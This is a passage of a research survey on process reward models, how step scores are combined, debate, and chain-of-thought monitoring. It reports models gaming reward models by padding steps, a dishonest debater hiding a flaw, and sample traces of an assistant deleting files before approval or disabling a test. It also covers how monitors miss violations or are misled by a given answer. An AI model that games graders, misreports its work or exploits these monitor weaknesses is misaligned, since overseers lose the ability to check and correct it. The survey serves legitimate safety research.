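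If a developer simply adds a coherence score to thirty other items, a model can offset low coherence as easily as a low score on any other item. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead give an overall score as much weight as the entire rubric when ranking answers. They argue that separately scored criteria can miss how the parts of an answer interact. On a benchmark that tests whether a grader picks the better answer, the rubric alone scored 77.0, the overall score alone 80.0, and the two together 84.7.

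The advantage was much smaller in training, where the weight of the overall score declined over time. Across three benchmarks of writing and instruction following, a model trained on the rubric alone averaged 47.2, and one trained on both scores averaged 47.8. An overall score might matter more in medicine, where the weighted sum hurt results most.

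## Process supervision: grading reasoning step by step

Process supervision grades the steps that lead to an answer, usually with a process reward model (PRM), while a rubric reward grades the finished answer. Most PRMs score each step with all the earlier steps as context, so they are less atomic than a checker like FActScore's, which receives one claim and a source.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained a PRM that reads a solution once, from beginning to end. After each step, it estimates the probability that the step is correct, using only what has been written so far. The PRM in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) similarly receives the question, the previous steps and the current step, and decides whether the current step is logically correct.

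Splitting also loses less information in process supervision, because a step is usually a line or paragraph of the solution as the model wrote it, and nobody has to break sentences into minimal claims. If the cyclist's doctor wrote "the pulse is slow and the blood pressure is high, so he needs a scan" on one line, the grader would see the "so" connecting the findings to the scan, as well as the earlier mention of a blow to the head.

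OpenAI's instructions to its human labelers include an example that a claim checker would get wrong. The problem is to solve $x^2+x=0$. The solution factors this into $x(x+1)=0$, divides by $x$ for the case where $x$ is not 0 to get $x+1=0$, and answers $x=-1$. This value does solve the equation, but the labeler should mark the last step as bad because the solution omits $x=0$, which also works. The labeler can see this omission only by reading the last step against the others.

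### Three meanings of a good step

PRMs differ in what their labels mean. Lightman and colleagues had people judge the correctness of 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition mathematics problems. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, is still widely used. A positive label meant that a step was correct and reasonable, a negative label that it was incorrect or unreasonable, and a neutral label that it was ambiguous.

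A correctness label also measures how well the step was explained. OpenAI told labelers that a good step should take no more than about 30 seconds to verify. If they needed pencil and paper, they were to mark the step as bad because the solution hadn't explained it well enough. *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends PRMs to other subjects, has a similar rule for steps that take a lot of effort to verify.

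*Math-Shepherd* (2023) dispensed with human labelers. It labels a step by its potential to lead to the right answer. A model writes several continuations from that point, and a program checks where they end up. If $K$ continuations give the answers $a_1,\dots,a_K$ and the right answer is $a^*$, the step's estimated chance of success is

$$\hat v=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}[a_k=a^*].$$

A strict rule could require a high $\hat v$, but a common rule passes the step if at least one continuation succeeds. Reinforcement learning with a PRM trained on such labels raised a small model's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on grade-school word problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on competition problems.

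A label can also record whether the solution has contained any error so far. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes annotators looking for the first significant error, meaning a step that is wrong or that makes the right answer unreachable unless someone revises it. Every step before it counts as correct and every step after it as incorrect. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains that later steps inherit an earlier error, so it is unclear what their individual correctness would mean.

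One of OpenAI's published examples shows how far these labels can diverge. A model had to find the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20!, the product of the numbers from 1 to 20. Its third step factors 200,000 as $2^5\cdot10^4$, which equals 320,000. The next ten steps correctly work out the prime factors of 20!. The last three combine the two results and reach 320,000 instead of the correct answer, 40,000.

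A grader who judged each step on its own would pass those ten steps, but all ten would fail if the label meant "no error so far." In Math-Shepherd, their labels would depend on whether any continuation corrected the third step. OpenAI's labelers stopped at the first error, so PRM800K has no labels for the rest of that solution.

### A sound leap without a reason

Experts often skip the reasoning between a set of facts and what the facts mean together. Suppose a model writes:

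> Ann tosses 11 fair coins and Ben tosses 10. By symmetry, the chance that Ann gets more heads than Ben is one half.

This is correct. Ann has one more coin than Ben, so she must get either more heads than he does or more tails, but not both, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The argument depends on the extra coin. If each of them tossed 10 coins, they could tie, and Ann's chance would be only 41%, although the second sentence would read the same.

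A labeler with 30 seconds may not see why symmetry gives one half, and would then have to mark the step as bad. This penalizes a sound inference for being hard to check, which is the kind of error that worries defenders of configural reasoning. A label based on continuations would pass the step, since a model that accepts it will answer correctly.

Grading a step by its continuations also rewards lucky guesses. If the model had written "Ann either gets more heads or she doesn't, so the chance is one half", the reason would be nonsense, but the continuations would still reach the right answer. The one-success rule is especially lenient. If a bad step leaves a 20% chance of reaching the right answer, at least one of eight continuations will succeed 83% of the time.

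| Step | Is it correct? | Do continuations succeed? | Any error so far? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound leap, no reason given | May fail as too hard to verify | Passes if the model can build on it | Passes if the grader sees that it follows |
| Right answer for a bad reason | Fails | Passes | Fails, with every later step |
| Mistake that a later step could fix | Fails | Passes if a continuation fixes it | Fails, with every later step |

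Continuation labels can also undervalue a leap in reasoning. If the model writing the continuations is too weak to build on a clever first step, few of them will succeed, and the step will get a low score. Jia and colleagues point out that the estimate depends on the model and the sampling method, and that a step's score reflects what happens after it rather than whether the step is right.

A single misjudgment does more harm with error-so-far labels. Jia and colleagues count a step as wrong if its conclusion is false or doesn't follow from what came before. The coin argument's conclusion does follow, but a grader that marked it as invalid would reject every later step too.

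### Product, minimum and mean

To choose between solutions, a developer has to turn many step scores into one. If $p_t$ is the score of step $t$ out of $T$, the usual choices are

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t,\qquad \min_t p_t,\qquad \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t.$$

Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores, while the PRM in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* takes their minimum. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, their product is the probability that the whole solution is correct, even if the steps aren't independent.

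The table compares invented solutions. The "leap" is a sound step that the grader scores at 0.5 because it can't verify whether the step follows.

| Solution | Product | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps at 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 19 steps at 0.98 and a leap | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 20 steps at 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 4 steps at 0.98 and a leap | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 40 steps at 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

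One uncertain step halves the product but hardly changes the mean. The long solution with the leap scores slightly lower on the product than the one with 20 slightly doubtful steps, much lower on the minimum and slightly higher on the mean. As the last two rows show, a solution with a leap can still score higher on the product if the leap replaces enough steps, because each extra step is another chance to go wrong, but having fewer steps does not in itself raise the minimum.

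Averaging step scores penalizes a leap in reasoning the least, but it is also the easiest method to exploit. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a reward that was 60% an overall verdict and 40% the share of steps that the PRM marked correct. The model learned to break simple operations into many tiny steps. A solution with three correct steps and one wrong one gets 75% of the step credit. If each correct step is split into four, the solution gets 12 out of 13, or 92%, with the same mistake in it. This reward worked worst of the four they tried. Another reward, which divided each step's credit by the number of steps, led models to put entire solutions into a single step.

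A sum is worse still. In *Stop Summation* (2025), a model trained on summed step rewards learned to produce only "thinking" steps, which scored well, and never solved the problem. The paper replaces the sum with the lowest score among the current and future steps:

$$G_t=\min(r_t,\dots,r_n).$$

Adding safe steps can't raise the minimum, so padding no longer helps. But the lowest-scoring step now determines the reward for every step before it. If the grader scores sound leaps too low, high scores on other steps can't offset the penalty. The rule that best resists padding is therefore also the most vulnerable to this error, although nobody seems to have measured the effect.

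None of these rules allows for a mistake that the model later corrects. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, give each step two probabilities. The "break" probability $\alpha_t$ is the chance that the step spoils reasoning that was valid, and the "repair" probability $\beta_t$ is the chance that it fixes reasoning that was not. If $g_t$ is the probability that the reasoning is valid after step $t$, then

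$$g_t=g_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t)+(1-g_{t-1})\beta_t.$$

If repair is impossible, this reduces to the product rule. Suppose the reasoning so far has only a 10% chance of being valid, and the next step has a 2% chance of breaking valid reasoning and an 80% chance of repairing invalid reasoning. The probability of validity rises to 82%, while the product rule would give 9.8%. The value of a step therefore depends on the state left by earlier steps, which is a simple kind of interaction. Compared with an established PRM, the method improved results by 5.6% on average when it guided a search for solutions and by 2.1% in reinforcement learning.

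### Finding the first error

ProcessBench, the standard test of step graders, contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems. The grader must find the earliest wrong step or conclude that there is none. Its score, F1, is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions, $a$, and on correct ones, $b$:

$$F_1=\frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

A grader that accepts everything therefore scores zero.

Human labels used to have a large advantage over automatic ones. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on PRM800K's human labels scores 56.5, compared with 28.9 for the same base model trained on Math-Shepherd's automatic labels. On the hardest group of problems, the scores are 44.3 and 7.7. The gap is consistent with the complaint that a step can lead to the right answer and still be wrong, though the two datasets also contain different solutions.

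Jia and colleagues tried to find errors using only the final answers. Their principle is that a chain of reasoning is as strong as its weakest link, so a wrong answer should count mainly against the point where the error most likely occurred. If the PRM estimates the probability $e_t$ that the solution contains an error by step $t$, they combine the estimates as

$$\hat e=\sum_t w_t e_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{\exp(e_t/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j/\tau)},$$

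and train $\hat e$ to match whether the final answer was wrong. The number $\tau$ sets how far the highest estimate dominates. With estimates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, a plain average gives 0.37 and the maximum gives 0.9. The formula gives 0.52 when $\tau$ is 1 and 0.87 when it is 0.2.

They had first tried the maximum, which matches the principle exactly. The PRM then gave useful scores only at the end of the solution, so it had in effect become a holistic grader. This happened because each estimate covers everything up to that step, so the last one covers the whole solution and is enough to predict the result.

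With a 7-billion-parameter model, the softer rule scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 38.1 for the next best method. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the scores were 37.6 and 30.9. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the rule still trails process reward models trained on human labels, and that a right answer reached through faulty reasoning violates their assumption.

In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) got much better results using final answers alone. Their method, TIPS, has a model read an entire solution, reason about it in writing, label each step and then predict whether the solution is correct. The reward depends only on that last prediction. With 3,200 training examples, a 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 60.3 to 85.2.

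| Step grader | What it learned from | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Continuations (Math-Shepherd) | 28.9 |
| Weakest-link PRM (Jia and colleagues) | Final answers | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Human labels (PRM800K) | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | No training as a grader | 60.3 |
| ScalePRM (Rahman and colleagues) | Majority votes over a model's own checks | 67.5 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | No training as a grader | 79.4 |
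| TIPS (Fan and colleagues) | Final answers | 85.2 |
| o1-mini | No training as a grader | 87.9 |

Nearly all of the gain from training TIPS depended on the written reasoning. Training raised F1 by 13.9 points when the model reasoned before giving its labels, but by only 0.7 points when the same model output only the labels. Requiring a grader to write down why a solution fails encourages it to look for the step that failed.

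Fan and colleagues also derive a condition for when this should work. Let $D$ be whether the solution is correct, $Y$ which of its steps are correct, $R$ what the grader can tell before it starts reasoning, and $Z$ the reasoning it writes. Then

$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\;\ge\;H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R).$$

The left side is how much the written reasoning reveals about the steps. The right side is the initial uncertainty about the result, minus a term for the grader's error rate $P_e$ and minus the uncertainty about the result that would remain after learning which steps were correct. If the result starts as a coin toss, the initial uncertainty is one bit, and a grader that is wrong 10% of the time subtracts 0.47 bits. If the step labels fully determine the result, the reasoning must then carry at least 0.53 bits about the steps. If the labels leave 0.53 bits or more undecided, the inequality no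 longer guarantees that the reasoning reveals anything about the steps.

Configural reasoning would cause trouble in that last term. The term is nearly zero in mathematics, because a solution with no wrong steps is almost always right. In a medical case, every step could be sound and the conclusion still wrong because the doctor never connected two of them.

### Choosing answers and training models

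A model that gets much better at finding errors may get only slightly better at choosing answers. Fan and colleagues had graders choose among eight solutions to each problem. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model chose a correct solution 72.8% of the time, which rose to 73.3% after TIPS raised its F1 by 25 points. Taking the most common answer gave 67.8%, and a perfect chooser would have reached 78.1%. In this test, TIPS combined both kinds of grading by discarding the solutions it judged wrong overall, then taking the remaining one with the highest mean step score.

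Lightman and colleagues found that a process reward model (PRM) clearly outperformed a model trained only to predict whether the final answer was right. Their PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2% of competition problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the answer-trained model and 61.3% for a majority vote. They didn't use the PRM to train the model that wrote the solutions. That would be a harder test, because the model could learn to exploit the PRM's mistakes.

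Rahman and colleagues tested this on six mathematics benchmarks. Their model averaged 34.5% before reinforcement learning, 43.9% after training on a check of its final answers and 47.4% after training on a PRM's grades. The PRM generated an explanation of whether each step was correct and then a judgment of the whole solution, but only the overall judgment counted toward the reward. When the PRM labeled the steps without explaining them, the average was 44.1%, about the same as with final-answer checks.

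Using the step labels directly can help if the developer blocks the obvious exploits. Rahman and colleagues' best reward did not penalize correct steps in failed solutions or reward incorrect steps in successful ones. Training with it gave an average score of 44.0% on three of the benchmarks, about 3 points higher than training with the overall verdict alone. However, without a penalty on extra steps, this reward too led models to inflate the number of steps.

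They also found a halo effect like the one in essay marking. A model given the right answer while labeling steps produced slightly worse training data than a majority vote among 16 checks made without it (66.4 versus 67.5 on ProcessBench). Rahman and colleagues explain that having the answer led the model to pass flawed steps in successful solutions and fail sound steps in unsuccessful ones.

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) found that policies quickly learned to game a process reward model (PRM) trained on human labels. A PRM trained without labels was more robust, though not perfectly so. For one small model, using this PRM as the reward gave a 4% gain in accuracy over rewarding correct answers.

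The clearest negative result comes from Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*. They trained three small models on two kinds of puzzle. In one, the model works out the price of a dish from a chain of price comparisons. In the other, it decides whether a conclusion follows from a set of rules. About half of the puzzles are missing a link in the reasoning, so the model has to recognize that the answer can't be determined from the premises.

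Liu and colleagues divided traces into steps in several ways and tried basing rewards on a model judge, on whether intermediate values matched the true ones, and on the model's uncertainty. They report that none of these rewards gave a useful learning signal with any model on either kind of puzzle, though they give no figures for these attempts. Rewards that seemed plausible for one kind of puzzle didn't carry over to the other.

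Part of the difficulty was that the models rarely solved the longer puzzles. Trained only on final answers, all three learned to reply "Unknown" to every price puzzle, which is right half the time. Adding a correct solution to each batch of attempts raised the best model's accuracy to 99.3%. The puzzles may also be a poor match for step rewards. "Unknown" is correct only if no chain of premises leads to the answer, and a model can derive every intermediate price correctly without showing that no such chain exists. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

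### Can separate people judge the parts?

Process supervision rests partly on an older idea, the factored cognition hypothesis, which *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) credits to Andreas Stuhlmüller. It holds that people can break tasks into small, mostly independent subtasks. If that is true of hard judgments, people could supervise an AI system whose work none of them fully understands, because each person would have to check only a small part.

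Stuhlmüller's research organization, Ought, tested the idea on arguments about movie reviews. In an experiment it published in 2020, each participant saw one step of a short argument, without the review or the other steps. Participants could reject some false claims because a step in the supporting argument was implausible. But they disagreed a lot about which steps were valid, and Ought considered the method brittle even for arguments of only a few steps.

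Some of that disagreement may have come from missing context. "You will not forget this film" can be praise or a warning, depending on the rest of the review. A PRM would do better because it sees the earlier steps. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against checkers that receive one claim at a time than against process supervision.

The obfuscated-arguments problem is harder to solve by adding context. It arose in research on debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a human judge examines only the step on which they disagree. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how a dishonest debater could win by giving a long argument for a false conclusion, with a flaw that neither side can locate. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can't point to a bad step.

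Suppose an argument has 100 steps and exactly one is false, but nobody can tell which. A careful judge gives each step a 99% chance of being true, which is the right estimate for each step taken alone. The mean and minimum of these scores are both 0.99 and their product is 0.37, although the argument is certain to contain an error.

A judge who knew that there was exactly one flaw, and took the steps in order, would do better. The first step has a 99 in 100 chance of being true. If it is true, the second has a 98 in 99 chance, and so on until the last step, which must be false if all the others are true:

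$$\frac{99}{100}\times\frac{98}{99}\times\cdots\times\frac{0}{1}=0.$$

So judging the steps separately causes the error, even if the judge assesses each one well. Letting judges see the earlier steps doesn't fully solve the problem, because real judges don't know how many flaws an argument contains.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes different rules. A prover breaks the problem into subproblems, and an estimator gives the probability that each claim is true. The paper proves that an honest estimator, using about as much computation as the prover, can win on average against a dishonest prover even when the argument is obfuscated. An honest prover can also always win, but only if its argument is stable, which roughly means that the conclusion doesn't change much when the estimates for its parts change slightly.

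The 100-step argument is unstable in this sense. Raising every estimate by one percentage point moves the product from 0.37 to 1, and lowering every estimate by one point moves it to 0.13. The paper acknowledges that some problems have only unstable decompositions, and that the rules then reject the prover's argument even if it is correct. A developer worried about deception may accept this in exchange for protection against bad combinations of plausible steps, but it is exactly the penalty on sound reasoning that the critics of atomic grading fear.

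Separate judging has benefits that may justify some loss. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, a model answered subquestions in separate contexts. Its stated reasoning then reflected more faithfully how it reached its answers, but it kept only some of the accuracy gain from ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

### Step grading outside mathematics

Most of this evidence comes from problems with a definite answer. Lightman and colleagues also tested their PRM on physics and chemistry exams, where it beat the answer-trained model by about 9 points in physics and 11 in chemistry. But those questions are much more like mathematics than like a diagnosis.

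In software testing, labels based on continuations seem to work reasonably well. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses them to train a PRM for models that write tests to expose bugs. People inspected 450 of the labels and agreed with 404 (90%). The method judges most steps by whether they maintain the chance of success relative to the previous step, so a sound step in a hard problem doesn't fail just because success is still unlikely.

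TIPS gained less on tasks in which a model searches for information or uses tools. On these tasks, the best grader found the first error in 49.1% of cases, up from 43.7%. A larger model improved by 17.2 points on one set of tasks and got 3.2 points worse on another. Fan and colleagues explain that a model may fail at these tasks because it omitted an action, gathered too little evidence or explored in an unproductive direction. Often no single step is clearly wrong, so the step labels leave much of the result undetermined. Fan and colleagues' formula predicts weak learning in such cases.

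*PRO-Step* (2026) grades models that search for documents and then answer a question. An audit measured how well one model's step labels agreed with a frontier model's, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.82 on the steps that gave an answer, 0.52 on the searches, and only 0.12 on the reasoning steps in between, where the grader had to decide whether the model had added anything new and useful. Those reasoning steps made up a tenth of the audit, so the 0.12 figure is imprecise, but they are where a model would work out what several documents mean together.

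## Monitoring chains of thought by step or as a whole

A chain-of-thought monitor reads the same kind of trace that process supervision grades, but to catch misbehavior rather than to improve the reasoning. It can make mistakes when the meaning of one step depends on another, whether it judges the steps one at a time or the trace as a whole.

A monitor has to look for different things depending on the question. Guan, Wang and colleagues propose three kinds of test in *Monitoring Monitorability*, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses them. In an intervention test, researchers make a change, such as adding a hint to a question, and the monitor has to detect whether it influenced the answer. In a process test, the monitor has to identify which of a few possible methods the model used. In an outcome-property test, it has to predict something about the result, such as whether the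 model cheated to get a high score on a coding task. The same trace can therefore get a yes for one question and a no for another. In an example from *OwlSight* (2026), the monitor's verdict is yes on whether a solution relied on the Pauli exclusion principle and no on whether it relied on the binomial theorem.

### Concerns that lie between steps

Some concerns are visible in a single line, such as "I will copy the customer's password." Others are not. Suppose an assistant writes:

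> I must get approval before deleting anything. I have deleted the old reports to free up space. The user has now approved deleting the old reports.

No sentence here is alarming alone. The fault is that the approval came after the deletion. In another case, a coding assistant writes:

> I will make the failing test pass automatically for now, so that I can check the rest of the program.

This was ordinary debugging if the model later restores the test and repairs the program, but cheating if it instead reports that every test passes.

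*Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists six kinds of faulty reasoning, several of which involve more than one step. A model may contradict something it wrote earlier, drift away from the original problem, or get stuck in a loop. In the paper's example of a loop, every step is correct, but after working out that half of 48 is 24 and checking that twice 24 is 48, the model repeats the two calculations endlessly.

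The table compares three ways of reading a trace.

| What the monitor sees | Deletion before approval | Test disabled, then restored | Can it stop the model partway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step alone | Can't see the order | Can't see the repair | Yes |
| Each step with all earlier steps | Can catch it at the deletion | May raise an alarm before the repair | Yes |
| The whole trace | Can catch it afterwards | Can see the repair | No |

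A monitor that judges each step in light of all the earlier ones has the whole trace by the last step. But it has already judged the earlier steps, and if a flag on any step counts against the whole trace, it can't withdraw a flag when later steps resolve the concern.

A monitor can still get these relations wrong when it sees the whole trace. OpenAI describes a consent test in which long traces confused the monitor about points such as whether approval had come before the code ran, and it missed two violations. In a coding test, the monitor wrongly treated some honest traces as suspicious because they contained shortcuts that the model had tried and then undone.

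### Physics solutions with a known first error

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct comparison of step-by-step and whole-trace reading in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. They studied ordinary physics mistakes because models rarely misbehave on demand and planted errors may not resemble real ones. Three leading models each solved 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, in numbered steps, producing 237 traces.

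Each trace received two labels, one for whether its final answer was correct and one for the first step that stated something false. Physicists labeled 174 of the traces, and two language models labeled all 237 through a structured debate. The lead author combined the results and settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. Of the traces, 130 had a correct answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a correct answer but an error in the reasoning. Locating the error was difficult, and when the physicists and the models both named a step, they chose the same one only 51% of the time.

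Eight models, including one of the three that had written the solutions, then acted as monitors. For whole-trace reading, a monitor saw the problem and the complete solution, decided whether the solution contained an error and, if so, identified the first one. For step-by-step reading, it saw the problem and the solution up to the current step, and decided whether that step introduced the first error. A trace counted as flagged if the monitor reported an error at any step. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed traces that the monitor flags and the share of clean traces that it passes, so guessing gives 0.5.

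| Average over eight monitors | Whole trace | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.614 |
| First error located exactly | 0.261 | 0.196 |
| Flawed traces missed | 0.383 | 0.422 |

Step-by-step reading did worse on all three measures. The difference in balanced accuracy is small, and the step-by-step figure of 0.614 falls within the margin of error for the whole-trace figure (0.605 to 0.666). The difference in locating errors is more convincing. The choice of monitor mattered much more than whether it read by step or as a whole. With whole traces, balanced accuracy ranged from 0.525 for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 0.844 for Claude Fable 5.

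Yeadon and colleagues warn that the comparison changed several things at once. A monitor reading step by step couldn't see the later steps, received the trace in pieces, and had to make a decision at every step, which gave it more chances to raise a false alarm. They take the result as evidence that monitoring a model while it works can be harder than reviewing a finished trace, but not as a measurement of how much harder.

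Step-by-step monitors did worse on average mainly because they missed more errors; extra false alarms don't seem to explain the result. If they caught about 58% of flawed traces and had a balanced accuracy of 0.614, they must have passed about 65% of clean ones, almost the same share as monitors that read whole traces. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it told the monitor to assume that someone had already checked the earlier steps. A monitor that noticed at step nine that step four was wrong had no way to report it.

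The experiment did not include a monitor that sees each step in isolation. The nearest evidence is Ought's experiment with movie reviews, in which people who saw one step of an argument often disagreed about whether it was valid. The physics task should also suit step-by-step reading fairly well, because every error in it belongs to a numbered step. By contrast, a deletion that precedes its approval may involve no false statement.

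The study also doesn't show whether monitors penalize sound leaps of reasoning. Its labeling rules did not count a plausible claim without a justification as an error, whereas OpenAI's instructions for process supervision had people reject steps they couldn't quickly verify. Researchers could use the 130 clean traces to check whether monitors falsely flag unexplained leaps more often than routine steps.

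### When the answer decides the verdict

A monitor that sees how a trace ends can judge the ending instead of the argument. To measure this, Yeadon and colleagues also gave the monitors the correct answer, labeled as correct, and warned them that a right answer doesn't imply sound reasoning. Average balanced accuracy rose from 0.637 to 0.796.

Part of the improvement came from the monitors passing 76% of clean traces instead of 66%. The rest came from traces with wrong answers, where they caught 30 percentage points more of the errors. On the 24 traces with a correct answer but flawed reasoning, they caught 8 points fewer, with a margin of error from a 20-point fall to a 3-point rise. A program that only compared final answers would have scored 0.888.

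Most of the flaws in those 24 traces did not harm the argument, but two left the correct answer without a valid justification. One question was whether fitting a mute to a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model answered "down" because the amplitude decreases. Amplitude is the wrong quantity, but the answer is correct because the mute's added mass lowers the frequency. A monitor that checks only the answer will pass this trace.

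Yeadon and colleagues then kept the traces fixed and changed only the answer marked as correct. They took 82 flawed traces with wrong answers and told seven of the monitors that each trace's own wrong answer was right. The share of traces flagged was about 66 percentage points lower than when the monitors had the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they had no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor working without an answer had located the error at exactly the right step. Given the false answer, the monitors passed the trace in 98 of those cases. Claude Fable 5, the best monitor without an answer, flagged 83% of the flawed traces when it had no answer and only 19% when it had the matching false answer.

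The reverse change produced false alarms. When the researchers gave the monitors a wrong answer that conflicted with a sound trace, flagging rose by 58 points. In 165 of the 199 new alarms, the monitor placed the error at a step in the middle of the reasoning, although the labels recorded no error there. This resembles the halo effect in essay marking.

Trusting an answer marked as correct is reasonable if such answers are reliable, but 16 of the 99 questions that Yeadon and colleagues examined closely had a faulty reference answer. The experiment also doesn't show how far a monitor relies on a trace's conclusion when it isn't marked as correct, as is usual in safety monitoring. Step-by-step monitors weren't given the false answers, so it is unclear whether reading by step would offer any protection.

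### How false alarms accumulate

Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 3% of sound steps, independently of one another, and one alarm flags the whole trace. The chance that it flags a clean trace of 20 steps is

$$1-(1-0.03)^{20}=0.46.$$

With 100 steps, the chance is 95%. To keep false alarms at 5% of 20-step traces, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one step in 390, and a threshold that strict would usually miss more real problems.

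False alarms do the most harm when real problems are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 traces contain a real problem and the monitor catches nine of them. At a 46% false-alarm rate, it would also raise about 4,600 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 500 would be genuine.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) point out in *E-valuator* that the scores within a trace generally depend on one another in complicated ways. If a model's style triggers a monitor, for example, the monitor may flag many steps of one trace and none of another. With a 3% false-alarm rate per step and 20 steps per trace, the share of clean traces flagged could be anywhere from 3%, if the same traces trigger every alarm, to 60%, if no trace triggers more than one.

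Sadhuka and colleagues tried to limit false alarms for the whole trace rather than each step. In one test, a model used tools to answer questions, and a second model estimated the chance of success after each action. The researchers compared several rules meant to stop failing attempts while flagging at most 40% of successful ones.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Successful attempts flagged | Failing attempts caught |
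|---|---|---|
| Any estimate falls below a fixed level | 60% | 84% |
| Any estimate falls below a level set from the worst estimates in past successes | 12% | 36% |
| The sequence of estimates so far looks more like a failure | 31% | 78% |

The last rule is their own method. It calculates how much more common the sequence of scores $S_1,\dots,S_t$ is among failing attempts ($p_0$) than among successful ones ($p_1$):

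$$M_t=\frac{p_0(S_1,\dots,S_t)}{p_1(S_1,\dots,S_t)}.$$

An alarm sounds when $M_t$ passes a threshold set using past successes. They estimated the ratio with logistic regression, which here amounts to a weighted sum of the scores so far. A good score can therefore offset a bad one, and this worked better than using only the worst score. As in Dawes's studies of prediction, a sum did well once it was fitted to outcomes.

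The method counts an attempt as successful if its final answer is right, so flagging the violin solution would be a false alarm. The limit on false alarms is an average over all successful attempts. If most of those were routine, the false alarms could fall mainly on the few that reached the right answer by an unusual route.

A step-by-step monitor can have a low false-alarm rate. Wang and colleagues built one that checks each step as the model writes it, with instructions not to mistake exploration for error. It let about 98% of valid reasoning continue and located the start of faulty reasoning with 92% accuracy. If each trace had 20 independent steps, the monitor would be wrongly flagging about one step in a thousand. These results are much better than those on the physics traces, but the tasks differ. Attackers had also corrupted some of the traces Wang and colleagues collected, and those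 may be easier to spot than a subtle mistake in physics.

### Judgments that never reach the page

Neither way of reading can evaluate a reason that the model didn't write down. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, looked for such omissions in 12 models whose traces are visible. Each multiple-choice question came with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer. In 10,506 cases, the model chose the wrong answer the hint suggested. Young then searched the trace and the final answer for words connected with the hint.

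| Where words connected with the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and final answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Reading the trace therefore reveals much more than reading the answer, but in about one case in eight neither contained any sign of the hint. This share was 2.4% when the hint was a professor's opinion and 38% when it was a visual pattern, although only 186 cases used a visual pattern. The difference would fit the idea that patterns are harder to report than statements, for models as for people, but the keywords may have worked less well for patterns.

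A keyword search also misses paraphrases, and it counts a word like "source" even when the model uses it for something else. Some of the models might have chosen the same wrong answer without the hint. The 11.8% is therefore only a rough estimate of how often a hint influenced a model's answer without the model mentioning it.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's chains of thought are harder to monitor than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because they are shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. Astra can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. In some tests, Astra's traces were harder to monitor even when they were as long as Sol's. For example, in a test involving patients' opinions on health questions, a change the researchers made shifted Astra's answers, but its traces gave reasons that seemed unrelated to it. Astra's final answers mentioned the influence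 more often than Sol's did. A monitor that reads only the trace could miss an influence that the answer mentions, although Young almost never found this pattern.

A trace can also continue after the model has settled on an answer. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tests for this by cutting off a trace partway and prompting the model to answer at once. According to Young's summary, it found from the models' internal activity that they often commit to an answer early and keep writing. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) warns that step-level monitors may then reward fluent writing that had no part in the decision. On some harder problems the model's answer does change partway through, so the paper doesn't conclude that long traces are generally empty.

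A trace can be wrong even when the model needs it to solve a problem. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) makes this point about school mathematics, where a monitor may find an incorrect derivation in a trace that the model depended on.

### Measuring whether a trace is readable and complete

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score traces from 0 to 4 on legibility, which is how easily a person can follow the text, and coverage, which is how much of the reasoning needed for the answer it contains. A language model assigns both scores after reading the whole trace. It scores only traces from hard problems that were solved correctly, since easy problems may not require written reasoning.

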